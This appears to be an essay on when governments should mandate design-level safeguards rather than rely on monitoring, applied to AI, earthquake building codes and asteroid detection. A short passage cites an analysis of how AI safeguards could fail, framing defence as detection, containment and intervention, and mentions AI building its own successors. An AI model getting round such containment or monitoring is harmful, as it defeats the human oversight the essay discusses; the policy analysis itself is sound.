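# Which AI hazards warrant mandatory design-level safeguards rather than monitoring alone

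## Designed-in safeguards, monitoring and how to choose between them

Governments reduce the danger from rare disasters in two main ways. They can require builders of houses, reactors or machines to include protection from the start, or they can watch for the danger and act once it appears. Legislators now face this choice over artificial intelligence (AI). Some safety measures under discussion would change how developers build and train a model, while others would only require someone to monitor for problems and report them.

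Governments can treat similar hazards very differently. Earthquakes and asteroid impacts can both destroy a city, and both are rare. The Planetary Society's *When to worry about an asteroid impact* gives a rate of up to one strike every thousand years for objects 50 to 150 metres across, which are large enough to wipe out a city. For objects above 140 metres, the asteroid researcher Richard Binzel put the average at one impact in about 25,000 years in Popular Science's *How often do asteroids come near Earth?* Areas prone to earthquakes usually have compulsory building codes. Buildings don't have to withstand asteroid impacts, but the US Congress directed NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects of 140 metres or more by 2020 (Nugent, 2025, *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*).

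Rarity explains some of this, since the asteroid figures cover the whole planet and the risk to any single city is far lower. The amount of warning explains more. The US Geological Survey (USGS) states that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake and that it does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. It can only calculate the probability of a significant earthquake in a given area over a number of years. The agency therefore works on safer structures rather than short-term prediction, according to the American Geosciences Institute's *Can earthquakes be predicted?*. Astronomers, by contrast, can track an asteroid and forecast a collision years ahead, which leaves time to deflect it.

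### What the terms mean

A design-level safeguard is a protection built into a structure, system or model before use, which works even if no one has noticed the danger. A fire door, for example, holds back flames whether or not anyone in the building is awake. Monitoring means watching for a hazard or its early signs so that someone can respond in time, and it includes incident reporting. A smoke alarm is a form of monitoring, since it doesn't put out the fire and helps only if people hear it and get out.

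Design-level safeguards differ from monitoring in that their protection doesn't depend on detection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI safeguards could fail, describes reactive defence as a chain from dangerous behaviour to detection, containment and then intervention. It adds that this order is not fixed, since containment can be in place beforehand and a preventive restriction can block an action that nobody has detected. The same equipment may therefore serve as either kind of protection. A vault door is a design-level safeguard if it stays locked, but part of monitoring if a guard shuts it on hearing an alarm.

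AI developers have their own version of the idea, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as "safety by design" for general-purpose AI. The report's first example is minimizing illegal, harmful and dangerous content in the training data. A model that wasn't trained on this material is less able to provide it, whoever asks. The report also includes risk evaluation before release, which fits the term less well because an evaluation protects nobody until the developer acts on the result.

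A mandate is a legal requirement backed by penalties, such as a statute obliging every car maker to fit seat belts. If a maker only promises seat belts in its brochure, that is a commitment, which it can drop the next year. A mandate can be a performance requirement, which sets the result and leaves the method to the builder. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) gives the example of plants growing beside a railway. A loose version of the rule requires the railway to keep them from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, and a tight version requires three feet of clearance from the track. Under either version, the railway chooses how to control the plants. A mandate can also be a prescriptive rule, which sets the method. A presentation by Coglianese gives the example of a rule to install a warning sign in a certain colour scheme.

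Performance requirements let firms look for the cheapest method and adopt new ones as technology changes, but they are harder to apply to disasters. An inspector can measure a smokestack's emissions with a meter, but nobody can directly measure performance against a rare catastrophe, as Coglianese and colleagues report from a workshop of regulators and researchers. Somebody has to predict that performance, usually with a model, and people then argue about whether the model is right.

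### Five criteria

Frequency is how often the harmful event is expected to happen, usually given as a probability per year. The owner of a safeguard pays for it every year and benefits only when the event happens, so a higher frequency favours building protection in. However, frequent events that each do little damage also give responders practice, which can make monitoring alone sufficient.

Localizability is how well one can say in advance which places, systems or developers a hazard concerns. If a map shows the dangerous areas, the law can limit the requirement to them. A design mandate for a hazard that could strike anywhere has to cover everything, whereas one network of telescopes can watch for asteroids for the whole planet. For AI, localizing a hazard mostly means identifying the organisations it concerns. A rule for the few companies that train frontier models (the most capable of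 their time) is a different undertaking from a rule for everyone who can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) and alter it at home.

Monitoring can provide most of the protection against a hazard if it gives comfortably more warning than the response requires. If it gives too little, safeguards must already be in place. Two days' notice of a storm, for example, is ample time to evacuate a coast but too little to build a sea wall.

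Design-level safeguards can require money, cause delays and make a system less useful. The greater these burdens are, the stronger the case for monitoring instead. They tend to be greater when a safeguard is added to something already built than when it is in the original plans, so a government that waits for proof of danger may impose greater burdens when it finally requires the safeguard.

Feasibility depends on whether a working safeguard exists and whether anyone can check compliance. A mandate is unlikely to work if either condition fails. If no one knows how to build the safeguard, the law effectively bans the product or merely creates paperwork. If inspectors cannot tell compliant products from non-compliant ones, careless firms can avoid the cost of the safeguard while careful firms bear it.

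Another list of criteria shows why warning time and feasibility belong here. In the 1999 working paper *Prometheus Unbound*, the risk researchers Klinke and Renn judged hazards by the extent and probability of damage, and by other properties including uncertainty, geographic spread, persistence, reversibility and the delay between trigger and harm. They then sorted the hazards into classes named after Greek myths. Nuclear power plants and meteorite impacts are both in the class "Sword of Damocles", for low probability and very high damage. Earthquakes are in "Cyclops", where the possible damage is fairly well known but the probability is not. Yet governments require built-in protection for reactors and for buildings in earthquake zones, but none against meteorites. The classes describe how severe a hazard is and how well it is understood, which is not enough to determine the remedy. Klinke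 and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, recommend the same set of strategies for both classes, from reducing the disaster potential to emergency management. Delay is their closest criterion to warning time, but they treat it chiefly as a reason people ignore a danger, because distant harm creates a false impression of safety. A long delay also allows time to act if someone is monitoring the hazard and has a response ready.

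### A test for adding a mandate

The criteria fit into a single comparison. Suppose that monitoring is already in place. A mandate is then worth adding when

p × L × (1 − m) × r > C

Here p is the probability of the event in a given year and L is the loss if it happens with no protection, so p × L is the expected yearly loss. Monitoring has a chance m of leading to a response that averts the loss, so a share 1 − m of the expected loss remains. The design averts a share r of that remainder, and C is its yearly cost.

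An event with a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year and a loss of $10 billion has an expected loss of $20 million a year. Suppose a design safeguard costs $5 million a year and averts 60% of the loss that monitoring misses. If monitoring averts only 5% of the expected loss (m = 0.05), the safeguard saves 20 × 0.95 × 0.6, or $11.4 million a year, which is more than twice its cost. If monitoring averts 90% (m = 0.9), the safeguard saves only $1.2 million a year, so monitoring alone is better. The event is equally likely and equally destructive in both cases, but the safeguard is worth its cost only when m is below about 0.58.

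The choice depends heavily on m, which can be low even when each step of a response is fairly reliable. A response requires three steps: someone detects the danger, someone with authority decides to act, and the action works in time. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, m is about 0.73, the design saves some $3.3 million a year, and the mandate is not worth its cost. If each succeeds eight times in ten, m drops to 0.51, the saving rises to $5.9 million, and the mandate is worth its cost.

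In the test, p is frequency and C is cost. Warning time mainly affects m, and feasibility affects r. Localizability also affects C. If officials know that the hazard threatens only one building in ten but cannot tell which one, they must impose the safeguard on all ten. The cost then rises from $5 million to $50 million, and even the case with almost no warning fails the test.

The comparison is a yes-or-no version of a standard economic model. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) assumes that society's goal is to minimize x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and h is the harm an accident causes. More care is worthwhile as long as it reduces expected harm by more than it costs.

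The arithmetic depends on three assumptions. One is that p is known. For earthquakes, it can be estimated from a long record. For AI, there are counts of reported incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites an OECD monitor with about 2,700 records in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025. But these records are clusters of media reports, so the total changes with press coverage and collection methods as well as with events. The counts are also of very little use for estimating the probability of a disaster that has not happened yet.

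The test also assumes that monitoring and design fail independently, but often they don't. An attacker skilled enough to evade monitoring may also be able to defeat the design safeguard. Suppose the design averts only 20% of the loss, instead of 60%, in the cases that monitoring misses. With m at 0.05, the saving falls from $11.4 million to $3.8 million, and the mandate no longer covers its cost. The value of r therefore has to reflect how the safeguard performs when monitoring has already failed, which is usually harder to establish than its average performance.

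Finally, the comparison assumes that monitoring averts either all of the loss or none of it. Some responses avert only part of it, as when a flood warning saves a family but not their house. In such cases, it is better to run the comparison separately for lives and for property than to use a single blended value of m.

This calculation is harder to apply when the loss is irreversible. A country that loses $10 billion once in five centuries can rebuild, so it may sensibly treat the danger as an annual cost of $20 million. If the loss leaves nobody to rebuild, there is no later period over which to average it. L then has no agreed value, and a large enough guess will justify any C. Nobody can estimate p from experience either, because the first event would also be the last. Klinke and Renn concluded that simply balancing risk against benefit is inadequate where damage may be global and irreversible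 and knowledge is poor, and they recommended precaution. That seems right, but precaution alone does not determine which remedy to use. A safeguard with an r of zero is worth nothing however large the loss, so m and r still need to be estimated even where p and L are little more than guesses. The dispute over how to act when p is unknown is sharpest for AI systems that build their own successors.

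### Why not wait and sue?

A builder who must pay for any harm already has a reason to install safeguards, and Shavell shows that in the simplest model this reason is exactly strong enough. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for all the harm he causes, so he bears both the cost of care, x, and the expected damages, p(x)h. He therefore minimises the same total that society would want minimised, even without regulation. The case for a mandate thus depends on where the model's assumptions fail.

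Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between liability after harm occurs and regulation beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the full harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Of these, inability to pay matters most for disasters. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 in assets whose pollution has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the firm can lose only its $100,000, so its own expected loss is $1,000 and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Any company, however large, is judgment-proof if the harm it could cause exceeds its assets.

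Compulsory insurance is one way around this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies the argument to frontier AI, explains that risk-based premiums make a firm pay for expected losses in advance and spread the payments over time. The law has to require this insurance because a firm gains nothing by insuring against damages it could never pay. Shavell adds that the insurer must be able to observe the firm's precautions, or the cover will make the firm less careful. The 2025 paper also observes that frontier AI has not yet caused frequent disasters, and without a history of claims, insurers have little basis for setting premiums.

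The chance that those responsible for harm will not be sued is another reason to favour regulation. People exposed to an odourless carcinogen may not know that it is harming them. Someone who loses savings to a phone scam that uses a cloned voice may know they were defrauded but never find out whose model produced the voice.

Running costs and knowledge tend to favour liability over regulation. Courts cost money only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator must inspect everyone all the time, and Shavell notes that liability's advantage may be significant when harm is unlikely. This counts against mandates for rare hazards unless the harm would exceed what the injurer can pay. Firms also generally know more than officials about their own products and the price of making them safer, and an official who misjudges will order the wrong precaution. A performance requirement reduces that problem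 because the regulator no longer has to choose the method. Shavell found the division of labour in practice broadly rational, with liability governing the typical private accident and the state directly constraining activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

Courts make mistakes too. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer modeled what happens when both courts and regulators misjudge whether a firm should have taken a precaution. In their model, replacing litigation with regulation is efficient when the activity is worth more to society than the harm that too little care might cause. A clear rule set in advance can be better for a useful industry than the threat of an unpredictable verdict.

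*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that work on responsible AI has leaned too heavily on rules set before harm occurs. Its reasoning is that AI systems behave in ways that emerge only in real use, so no list of risks drawn up beforehand can be complete, and the law needs better ways to respond afterwards. This reasoning holds for unforeseen harms but is much weaker for foreseen harms that no company could pay for. The paper also cites legal scholarship that finds existing liability rules inadequate for AI. Shavell concludes that any of the methods, or a combination, could be best depending on the context.

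### A four-way sorting of AI risks

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, published its own scheme for prioritising AI risks, developed by a programme with co-leads in Beijing and Cambridge. The scheme rates each risk situation on two scales, urgency and potential consequences. Urgency combines how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long intervention remains possible. Potential consequences combine the reach, duration and reversibility of the harm. The two ratings together assign each situation one of four priorities.

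| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Relatively localized | Rapid response | Incident reports, coordination among platforms, warnings and remedies for victims |
| Lower, with a long window | Widespread, building up gradually | Long-term monitoring | Tracking effects on jobs and schooling, then adjusting use |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Pre-deployment safeguards | Tests for dangerous capabilities, limits on use, postponed release, means of human takeover and rollback |
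| Lower | Localized and easily corrected | Routine management | Quality control, human review, user feedback |

The judgments are qualitative, with no numerical thresholds, and the writing group expects positions to shift as capabilities spread and safeguards improve. Two situations within one risk area can also fall in different boxes.

Much of this agrees with the five criteria. Both favor monitoring when there is a long window for intervention, as with asteroids, and protection in advance when the harm is grave and there is little time to react. Potential consequences correspond roughly to L, except that reversibility is explicit here and not in the arithmetic. The urgency scale is a problem because it combines frequency and warning time in one judgment. The two agree for fraud with cloned voices, which is frequent and quick, but they conflict for an earthquake, which is very rare at any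 given place and leaves no time to react. A single urgency score could therefore be high or low for sudden, rare disasters, where the choice between design and monitoring matters most. In practice, the World Internet Conference group bases its judgment on the short window and the severity. It describes real-world exposure to catastrophic risks as limited, but still asks for caution in research and development as well as in deployment where advances could lead towards superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or substantially exceeds the best human performance across important domains.

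Neither scale accounts for localizability, cost or feasibility, so a risk can fall in the box for pre-deployment safeguards even when no effective safeguard exists or the only one available would cost more than it saves. The box also mixes limits on what a model may do, which are design-level safeguards, with human takeover and rollback, which protect people only after someone has noticed a problem. Noticing problems, like responding to them rapidly, requires someone to collect reports. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries the group assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

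## Earthquakes: why resistant buildings are compulsory

According to NEHRP (2012), the federal programme for reducing earthquake losses, engineers in most American towns and cities design new buildings to the International Building Code, which has a new edition every three years. This model code becomes law only when a state or local government adopts it, with or without amendments. Its earthquake rules use a map of how strongly the ground may shake to set the forces that a particular building must withstand.

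### How the code sets a building's strength

To make the hazard map, USGS seismologists estimate how often earthquakes of each size occur on each fault or in each earthquake zone, using instrument records, historical accounts and the marks that older earthquakes left in the soil. They then estimate how strongly each earthquake would shake a given site, which depends on the distance and the rock in between. They combine these estimates into a hazard curve, which gives the yearly chance that shaking at the site will exceed any given strength.

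Earlier maps used a single point on that curve, the level of shaking that had a 2% chance of being exceeded at a site in 50 years, or roughly once in 2,500 years. *Risk-targeted versus current seismic design maps for the conterminous United States* (2007) explains that this gives every building the same risk of collapse only if each one fails at exactly the shaking on the map. Real buildings vary, so one with a bad joint may fall in weaker shaking while its neighbour survives much stronger shaking.

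Newer maps are therefore based on a target for the risk of collapse itself, 1% in 50 years. The USGS seismologist Arthur Frankel outlined the method in *Characterizing Earthquake Hazard of the New Madrid Region* (2010). Map makers combine the hazard curve with a fragility curve, which gives the chance of collapse at each strength of shaking, to find the design strength that brings the total risk to 1%.

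The engineering standard behind the code also allows up to a 10% chance of partial or total collapse in the strongest shaking it covers, according to Structure magazine (2015). The limit is 6% for buildings such as large schools and 3% for essential ones such as hospitals. A 10% chance is compatible with the 1% target because such shaking is rare. If it came once in 2,500 years and always carried a 10% chance of collapse, the risk over 50 years would be 0.2%. The rest of the 1% comes from stronger shaking, in which collapse is more likely, and from weaker shaking, which is less dangerous but much more frequent.

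The engineer then multiplies the mapped shaking by two-thirds, because a building that meets the code normally has some reserve strength. The engineer uses the result to calculate the sideways forces on the frame and walls, and chooses joints that will bend before they break.

The maps depart from the 1% target near some well-known active faults, where they cap the shaking at what a typical large earthquake on that fault would produce. *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* (2020) reports that the remaining risk is higher there, mainly in coastal California. Without a cap, the maps would in places have required much stronger construction than California's existing rules did, so cost influences the code even though its stated aim is a level of risk.

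The target also concerns only collapse. US codes allow extensive damage as long as the building can still withstand aftershocks and parts such as ceilings and cladding don't threaten lives, according to *Earthquake Resilience* (2025). People can therefore leave a compliant building unhurt but never be able to move back in. The legal minimum doesn't require designing for quick recovery, although Elsibaie, Zhang and colleagues found in a technical note for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that this would save substantial amounts on repairs.

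### Why a warning is no substitute

Nobody can predict earthquakes, so seismologists can only offer probabilities in advance. *The Fault Beneath Silicon Valley* (elmerdata) cites a USGS estimate of a 72% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more will strike the San Francisco Bay region before 2043. That is reason enough to build well, but people can't use it to decide when to leave their buildings.

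Early-warning networks detect an earthquake only after it has begun. Sensors near the fault register the first, fast waves, and a computer sends out an alert ahead of the slower waves that do most of the damage. These travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second, so they reach a city 70 kilometres away about 20 seconds after the earthquake starts. Detecting the earthquake and delivering the alert take up several of those seconds. Places right beside the fault, where the shaking is usually worst, get almost no warning.

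A warning of ten or fifteen seconds gives people time to slow a train or get under a table, which can prevent some injuries, but not to empty a block of flats or strengthen a wall. In the p × L test, m is therefore close to zero for buildings and only somewhat higher for the people inside them. Seismometers are still essential, mainly because their records go into the hazard map.

### What resistance costs and saves

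The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2018) compared one year of new US construction built to the 2018 model codes with the same construction built to 1990 design practice. The extra earthquake strength and stiffness cost about $580 million and avoided $6.9 billion in later losses, or $12 for every dollar spent. The study assumed that buildings last 75 years and discounted future savings by 2.2% a year. It counted losses from repairs, deaths, injuries, post-traumatic stress, temporary shelter, lost business, search and rescue, and the loss of services such as fire stations.

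Because 1990 buildings already had some earthquake resistance, the ratio measures the value of three decades of tightening the code, not the value of having one at all. The ratio is also sensitive to the discount rate. A saving of $1 a year for 75 years is worth about $37 today at 2.2%, but only $14 at 7%, a rate the US budget office has used. If the savings arrive evenly, the higher rate cuts the ratio from 12 to between 4 and 5.

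The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) reports that the International Code Council, which publishes the codes, helped fund this part of the study, although 24 independent experts reviewed it. Even at the higher discount rate, the rules would pay for themselves on a national average unless the study overstated their benefits more than fourfold.

Compliance is cheap for new buildings. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) estimates that improvements to the codes for all natural hazards have added only about 1% to construction costs since 1990. Further strength would bring smaller but still good returns. Making new buildings in earthquake country up to three times stronger and stiffer than the code requires would cost another $1.2 billion for each year of construction and save $4.3 billion. This suggests that the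 legal minimum is too low in some places.

Builders may not make buildings earthquake-resistant unless they have to, even though resistance is well worth the cost. ENR's *Adopting Latest Codes Helps Mitigate Natural Hazards, Study Says* reports that tenants gain the most from it. But the developer decides how much steel to use, and tenants have little reason to pay extra rent for steel inside a concrete column, because they can't see it and have only the developer's word that it is there.

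### The dispute over Memphis

A national average is a poor guide to places where strong earthquakes are rare. Memphis, Tennessee, lies near the New Madrid seismic zone, where three great earthquakes struck in the winter of 1811–12. Frankel lists similar sequences around the years 1450 and 900. Since 1900, the zone has produced nothing stronger than moderate earthquakes. In the early 2000s, local authorities were considering a new building code that would raise earthquake requirements to roughly southern California's level.

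Seth Stein, a seismologist at Northwestern University, and colleagues argued in 2003 that the new code would cost far more than it saved. Builders in the Memphis area put up about $2 billion of buildings a year, and Stein's group thought the code might add 10% to that, or $200 million. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) put the city's expected earthquake losses at $17 million a year. The group noted that spending on stronger schools would leave less money for teachers. It suggested, as one alternative, planning for the shaking expected once in 500 years, as planners do for floods, instead of once in 2,500.

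The two totals are not quite comparable, because the $17 million covers one year of losses to every building in the city, while the $200 million pays for decades of protection for the new ones. Looking at a single building is fairer. FEMA's figures imply expected damage of $388 a year for every $1 million of building value in Memphis, and $3,168 in San Francisco. For a $10 million building, p × L is therefore about $3,900 a year in Memphis and $31,700 in San Francisco. If warning averts none of this damage and a stricter design averts 60%, the design saves about $2,300 a year in Memphis and $19,000 in San Francisco.

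If the stricter design adds 3%, or $300,000, to the price of the building, that comes to about $8,200 a year over 75 years at a 2.2% discount rate. The requirement then easily passes the test in San Francisco and clearly fails it in Memphis. The building and the safeguard are the same in both cities, and nearly all of the difference comes from how often strong shaking occurs.

On these figures, the stricter design is worth having in Memphis only if it adds less than about 0.9% to the price, or about 1.7% if avoided deaths, injuries and disruption are worth as much as the avoided damage. Estimates of the added cost vary widely. In FOX13's *Proposed earthquake building codes get researchers, commissioners shaking*, Joseph Tomasello, an engineer who worked with Stein, put it at 10 to 15% for houses. In the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Good vs evil in central US earthquake hazard analysis*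 (2011), the chair of an expert panel on the New Madrid hazard put it at "a few percent". The Memphis code is not worth its cost at either figure, but it could be at the 1% that the National Institute of Building Sciences found nationally.

The two sides also disagree about how often large earthquakes occur. Satellite positioning shows that the ground around New Madrid is barely deforming, and Stein reasons that a fault must build up strain again before it can produce another great earthquake. Frankel replied that evidence of large earthquakes over 4,000 years outweighs 10 to 15 years of satellite data that are open to several interpretations. *Earthquake hazard in the New Madrid Seismic Zone remains a concern* (Frankel, Applegate and colleagues, 2009) reports that experts at a 2006 workshop also saw no convincing reason in such data to lower the hazard estimate. The panel chair called Stein's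 view highly speculative, though "conceivably correct". A study described in the University of Kentucky's *USGS Maps for Central U.S. Overstate Earthquake Hazard in Western Kentucky* supported the critics.

The estimated risk depends heavily on the choice of model because there are so few past sequences to go on. Frankel put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7.3 to 8.0 in the next 50 years at 7 to 10%. Stein's group assumed that great earthquakes recur about every 500 years, give or take 100, and calculated a chance of 0.4% or 0.01%, depending on the statistical distribution of the intervals. Both of the group's figures are low because the last great earthquake was only two centuries ago. Frankel's calculation allows for much more irregular intervals, which makes an early repeat more likely. But Stein's economic argument doesn't depend on a low estimate of frequency. The 3% example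 fails even with FEMA's loss figures, which are based on the USGS maps.

The strongest argument for the stricter code is fairness. A national target of 1% gives a resident of Memphis the same protection from collapse as a resident of San Francisco, whatever the cost. The target can require similar strength in both cities because New Madrid's rare earthquakes are very large and the hard rock of the eastern United States carries shaking further. Frankel's design values for peak ground acceleration are 33% of gravity in Memphis and 44% in San Francisco. Anyone who thinks people are entitled to equal safety can accept that the Memphis code fails a cost-benefit test and still support it. The p × L test can't settle whether people are entitled to equal safety, but it does show how much it costs.

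Memphis relaxed its rules. Frankel (2008) objected in *The balance*, a mailing-list message to Tomasello, that the new design level was well below the shaking expected in a repeat of the 1811–12 earthquakes. The later move to collapse-risk maps lowered national design values around New Madrid by up to about 30%, which narrowed the gap between them and Memphis's rules. Shelby County, which includes Memphis, adopted national guidelines in 2012, and FOX13 later reported that commissioners had advanced an ordinance to ease the rules again.

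### Strengthening buildings that already stand

A code for new construction does not make existing buildings safer. In San Francisco, many old wooden apartment blocks have a ground floor that is mostly garage or shopfront, with few solid walls to resist sideways movement. In an earthquake, that floor can collapse and bring down the flats above. *Informing a Retrofit Ordinance* (2012), a risk study for the city, counted 4,400 such buildings, which housed 8% of the population.

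In April 2013 San Francisco made it compulsory to strengthen certain older wooden buildings. According to Structure magazine (2019), the ordinance applies to those with five or more homes and at least three storeys, or two above a basement or crawl space, if their construction permit dates from before 1978 and nobody has strengthened them since. An official can check most of these criteria from records and by looking at the building from the street. The City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lee & Supervisors Sign City's Mandatory Seismic Retrofit Program* describes how the city sorted the buildings into four tiers with staggered deadlines, and how banks offered loans to the owners.

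Officials expected the work to cost $60,000 to $130,000 per building, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco OKs quake retrofitting for at-risk buildings* (2013). Earlier attempts at compulsory retrofits had largely failed, the article noted, but owners largely complied with this one. After two years, only 18 owners had failed to have their buildings inspected, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *Retrofit Law Has Nearly 100% Compliance Rate, So Far*. By 2017, the city reported 99% compliance with the deadlines to date and had issued permits covering almost 48,000 homes, according to SF Apartment (2017).

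The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* estimates that retrofits of this kind save about $12 for every dollar spent, about the same return as the code for new buildings. But these retrofits are unusually easy, because the weakness is confined to one floor that a contractor can reach without rebuilding the rest. Stein's group estimated that retrofitting critical buildings such as hospitals costs 25 to 33% as much as building new ones. At the Memphis Veterans Medical Center, designers removed nine of the tower's 14 floors because strengthening them would have cost too much. The institute considers it an open question what to do about thousands of vulnerable concrete and steel-frame buildings. A city that delays its code therefore keeps adding buildings it may never be able to afford to fix.

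### Turkey's unenforced code

Turkey had earthquake rules long before February 2023, when two huge earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people in the country's south. Many of the buildings that fell didn't comply with those rules. GZERO Media's *Will Turkey's lax building standards cause Erdogan's downfall?* gives an estimate that as many as 75,000 of the buildings hit were below standard, and describes officials taking bribes to overlook poor concrete and missing steel.

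The government had also sold exemptions. Under a programme it launched shortly before the 2018 elections, owners could pay a fine instead of fixing buildings that broke the code, The Independent reported. Turkey has had more than ten such amnesties since 2001, according to the Baker Institute's *Lessons From the 2023 Kahramanmaraş Earthquake*. In 2018 the environment ministry said that more than half the country's buildings, almost 13 million, broke the regulations, according to MyJoyOnline's *Turkey earthquake anger at building standards grows*. A builder who expects an amnesty will treat the penalty as a fee, probably smaller than the cost of the steel that the code requires. Prosecutors began investigating contractors after the earthquakes, but the law should have ensured sound construction beforehand, as LSE (2023) observed.

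The engineering worked fairly well where builders applied it. According to Temblor, buildings that met the current code were less likely to collapse, though some did. Of the 20,000 education buildings in the affected area, many of them modern and made of reinforced concrete designed to bend, only about 5% collapsed or suffered moderate or severe damage. Schools differ from private flats in more than compliance, so the comparison is imperfect, but a lack of technical knowledge was probably not the main cause of the disaster.

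Evasion can be hard to see in a benefit-cost ratio. If half of all builders ignore a code, society loses half the benefit but also avoids half the cost, so the ratio stays the same. The residents of the unsafe half still carry the full risk, often without knowing it. Inspection has to happen during construction, because concrete soon hides the steel. San Francisco had a few thousand buildings to check, and a public database showed the status of each. In Turkey there were millions of violations, which the government repeatedly forgave.

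### Verdict

Strong earthquakes are frequent enough in places like California and Turkey to justify requiring resistant buildings, but in Memphis the case depends on keeping the extra cost near 1%. Hazard maps show where the rules should apply, and a city can list its weakest buildings. Monitoring can't replace strong buildings because it gives only seconds of warning. Resistance adds little to the cost of new construction, but retrofits range from moderately expensive to prohibitive. Engineers can readily design resistant buildings, but getting them built depends on inspectors who visit during construction and a government that doesn't pardon violations. Where strong shaking is frequent, earthquakes warrant a mandate for new buildings, and for old ones with a weakness that is cheap to fix.

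## Asteroids: why governments watch the sky and do not reinforce buildings

An asteroid can strike anywhere on Earth, so no hazard map can show where to strengthen buildings. Protection depends instead on finding the asteroid and calculating its orbit long before it arrives.

### How a moving dot becomes a probability

A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times in a night, and an asteroid shows up as a dot that moves between photographs. Astronomers measure the dot's position against the stars and fit an orbit to the measurements. After only a few nights, many slightly different orbits fit equally well. When astronomers project these orbits several years ahead, the possible positions spread into a long, thin region. The impact probability is roughly the share of that region that Earth covers.

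Suppose the region is 1 million kilometres long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along it. Earth is about 13,000 kilometres across, so the probability of impact is about 1.3%. More observations then shrink the region to 400,000 kilometres. If Earth is still inside, the probability rises to about 3%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. Usually the next reduction leaves Earth outside and the probability drops to zero, as happened with Apophis, which ScienceAlert cites as an earlier false alarm. Before a real impact, it would keep rising towards 100%.

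None of this works for an asteroid that nobody has found. Congress set a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects of 140 metres or more by 2020. In *The Worst Case*, the philosopher Joel Marks (2022) put the total number of these objects at about 25,000. Astronomers had found roughly two-fifths of them by 2021. A lack of money was one reason for the shortfall. GiveWell cites an estimate that reaching the goal even by 2030 would take $50 million a year, when the government was spending about $20 million. NASA faced no penalty for missing the deadline, so the goal was weaker than a mandate.

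Asteroids are also hard to see. Many are as dark as charcoal, and telescopes on the ground rely on reflected sunlight and lose time to daylight and bad weather. NASA's planned space telescope, NEO Surveyor, will look for their heat instead. According to Scientific American's *Why an Asteroid Strike Is like a Pandemic*, it could find more city-killing asteroids in ten years than all ground telescopes had found in thirty. When that article appeared in 2021, the hope was for a start as early as 2026. In October 2026 the spacecraft was still in development, though NASA (2026) announced that its sunshade was ready. The shade keeps the telescope cold, as Maglione (2026) explains in *Completato lo scudo solare del telescopio spaziale NEO Surveyor della NASA*. A warm telescope would give off its own infrared light, which would drown out the infrared light from the asteroids.

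### The alarm over 2024 YR4

In late 2024, a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. The chance passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Sputnik Türkiye's *2032 kıyamet senaryosu sil baştan, Gezegenimizi savunabilecek miyiz?* (2026) puts the peak at 3.1%. The asteroid was briefly the most dangerous discovered in 20 years, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

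Further observations soon ruled out a collision with Earth in 2032 but left a 4.3% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. The asteroid then faded from view, and astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to see it again. One team found two brief opportunities to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope, on 18 and 26 February 2026. These observations showed that it would miss the Moon by about 21,200 kilometres. NASA (2026) explained that the asteroid's path had not changed and only the precision of the forecast had improved. The latest assessment, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026), gives a diameter of about 61 metres and rules out any impact on Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

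The false alarm took up some telescope time and caused some public worry. If the danger had been real, governments would have had almost eight years to prepare. But the asteroid had made its closest approach to Earth two days before anyone noticed it, so if it had been on course to hit on that pass, there would have been no warning.

### A tested way to respond

On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. The pair made a convenient target because telescopes on Earth could time the small asteroid's orbit before and after the crash. The orbit had taken about 11 hours and 55 minutes, and the impact shortened it by roughly 32 minutes, or 4.5%. *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (Greenwood, 2026) describes DART as the world's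 first test of technology for deflecting an asteroid.

In November 2026 the European spacecraft Hera sent back the first close views of the damage DART did to the asteroid Dimorphos. The impact had flattened one face into a crater as wide as the asteroid itself, according to ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) and Lea's *Hera spacecraft gets 1st up-close look at stadium-sized hole punched in asteroid* (2026). Scientists had disagreed about whether to expect a crater, a change of shape or neither. The effect of an impact matters for planning because debris flying off an asteroid adds to the push. The amount of debris depends on what the asteroid is made of, so one success doesn't guarantee the same result on a different asteroid.

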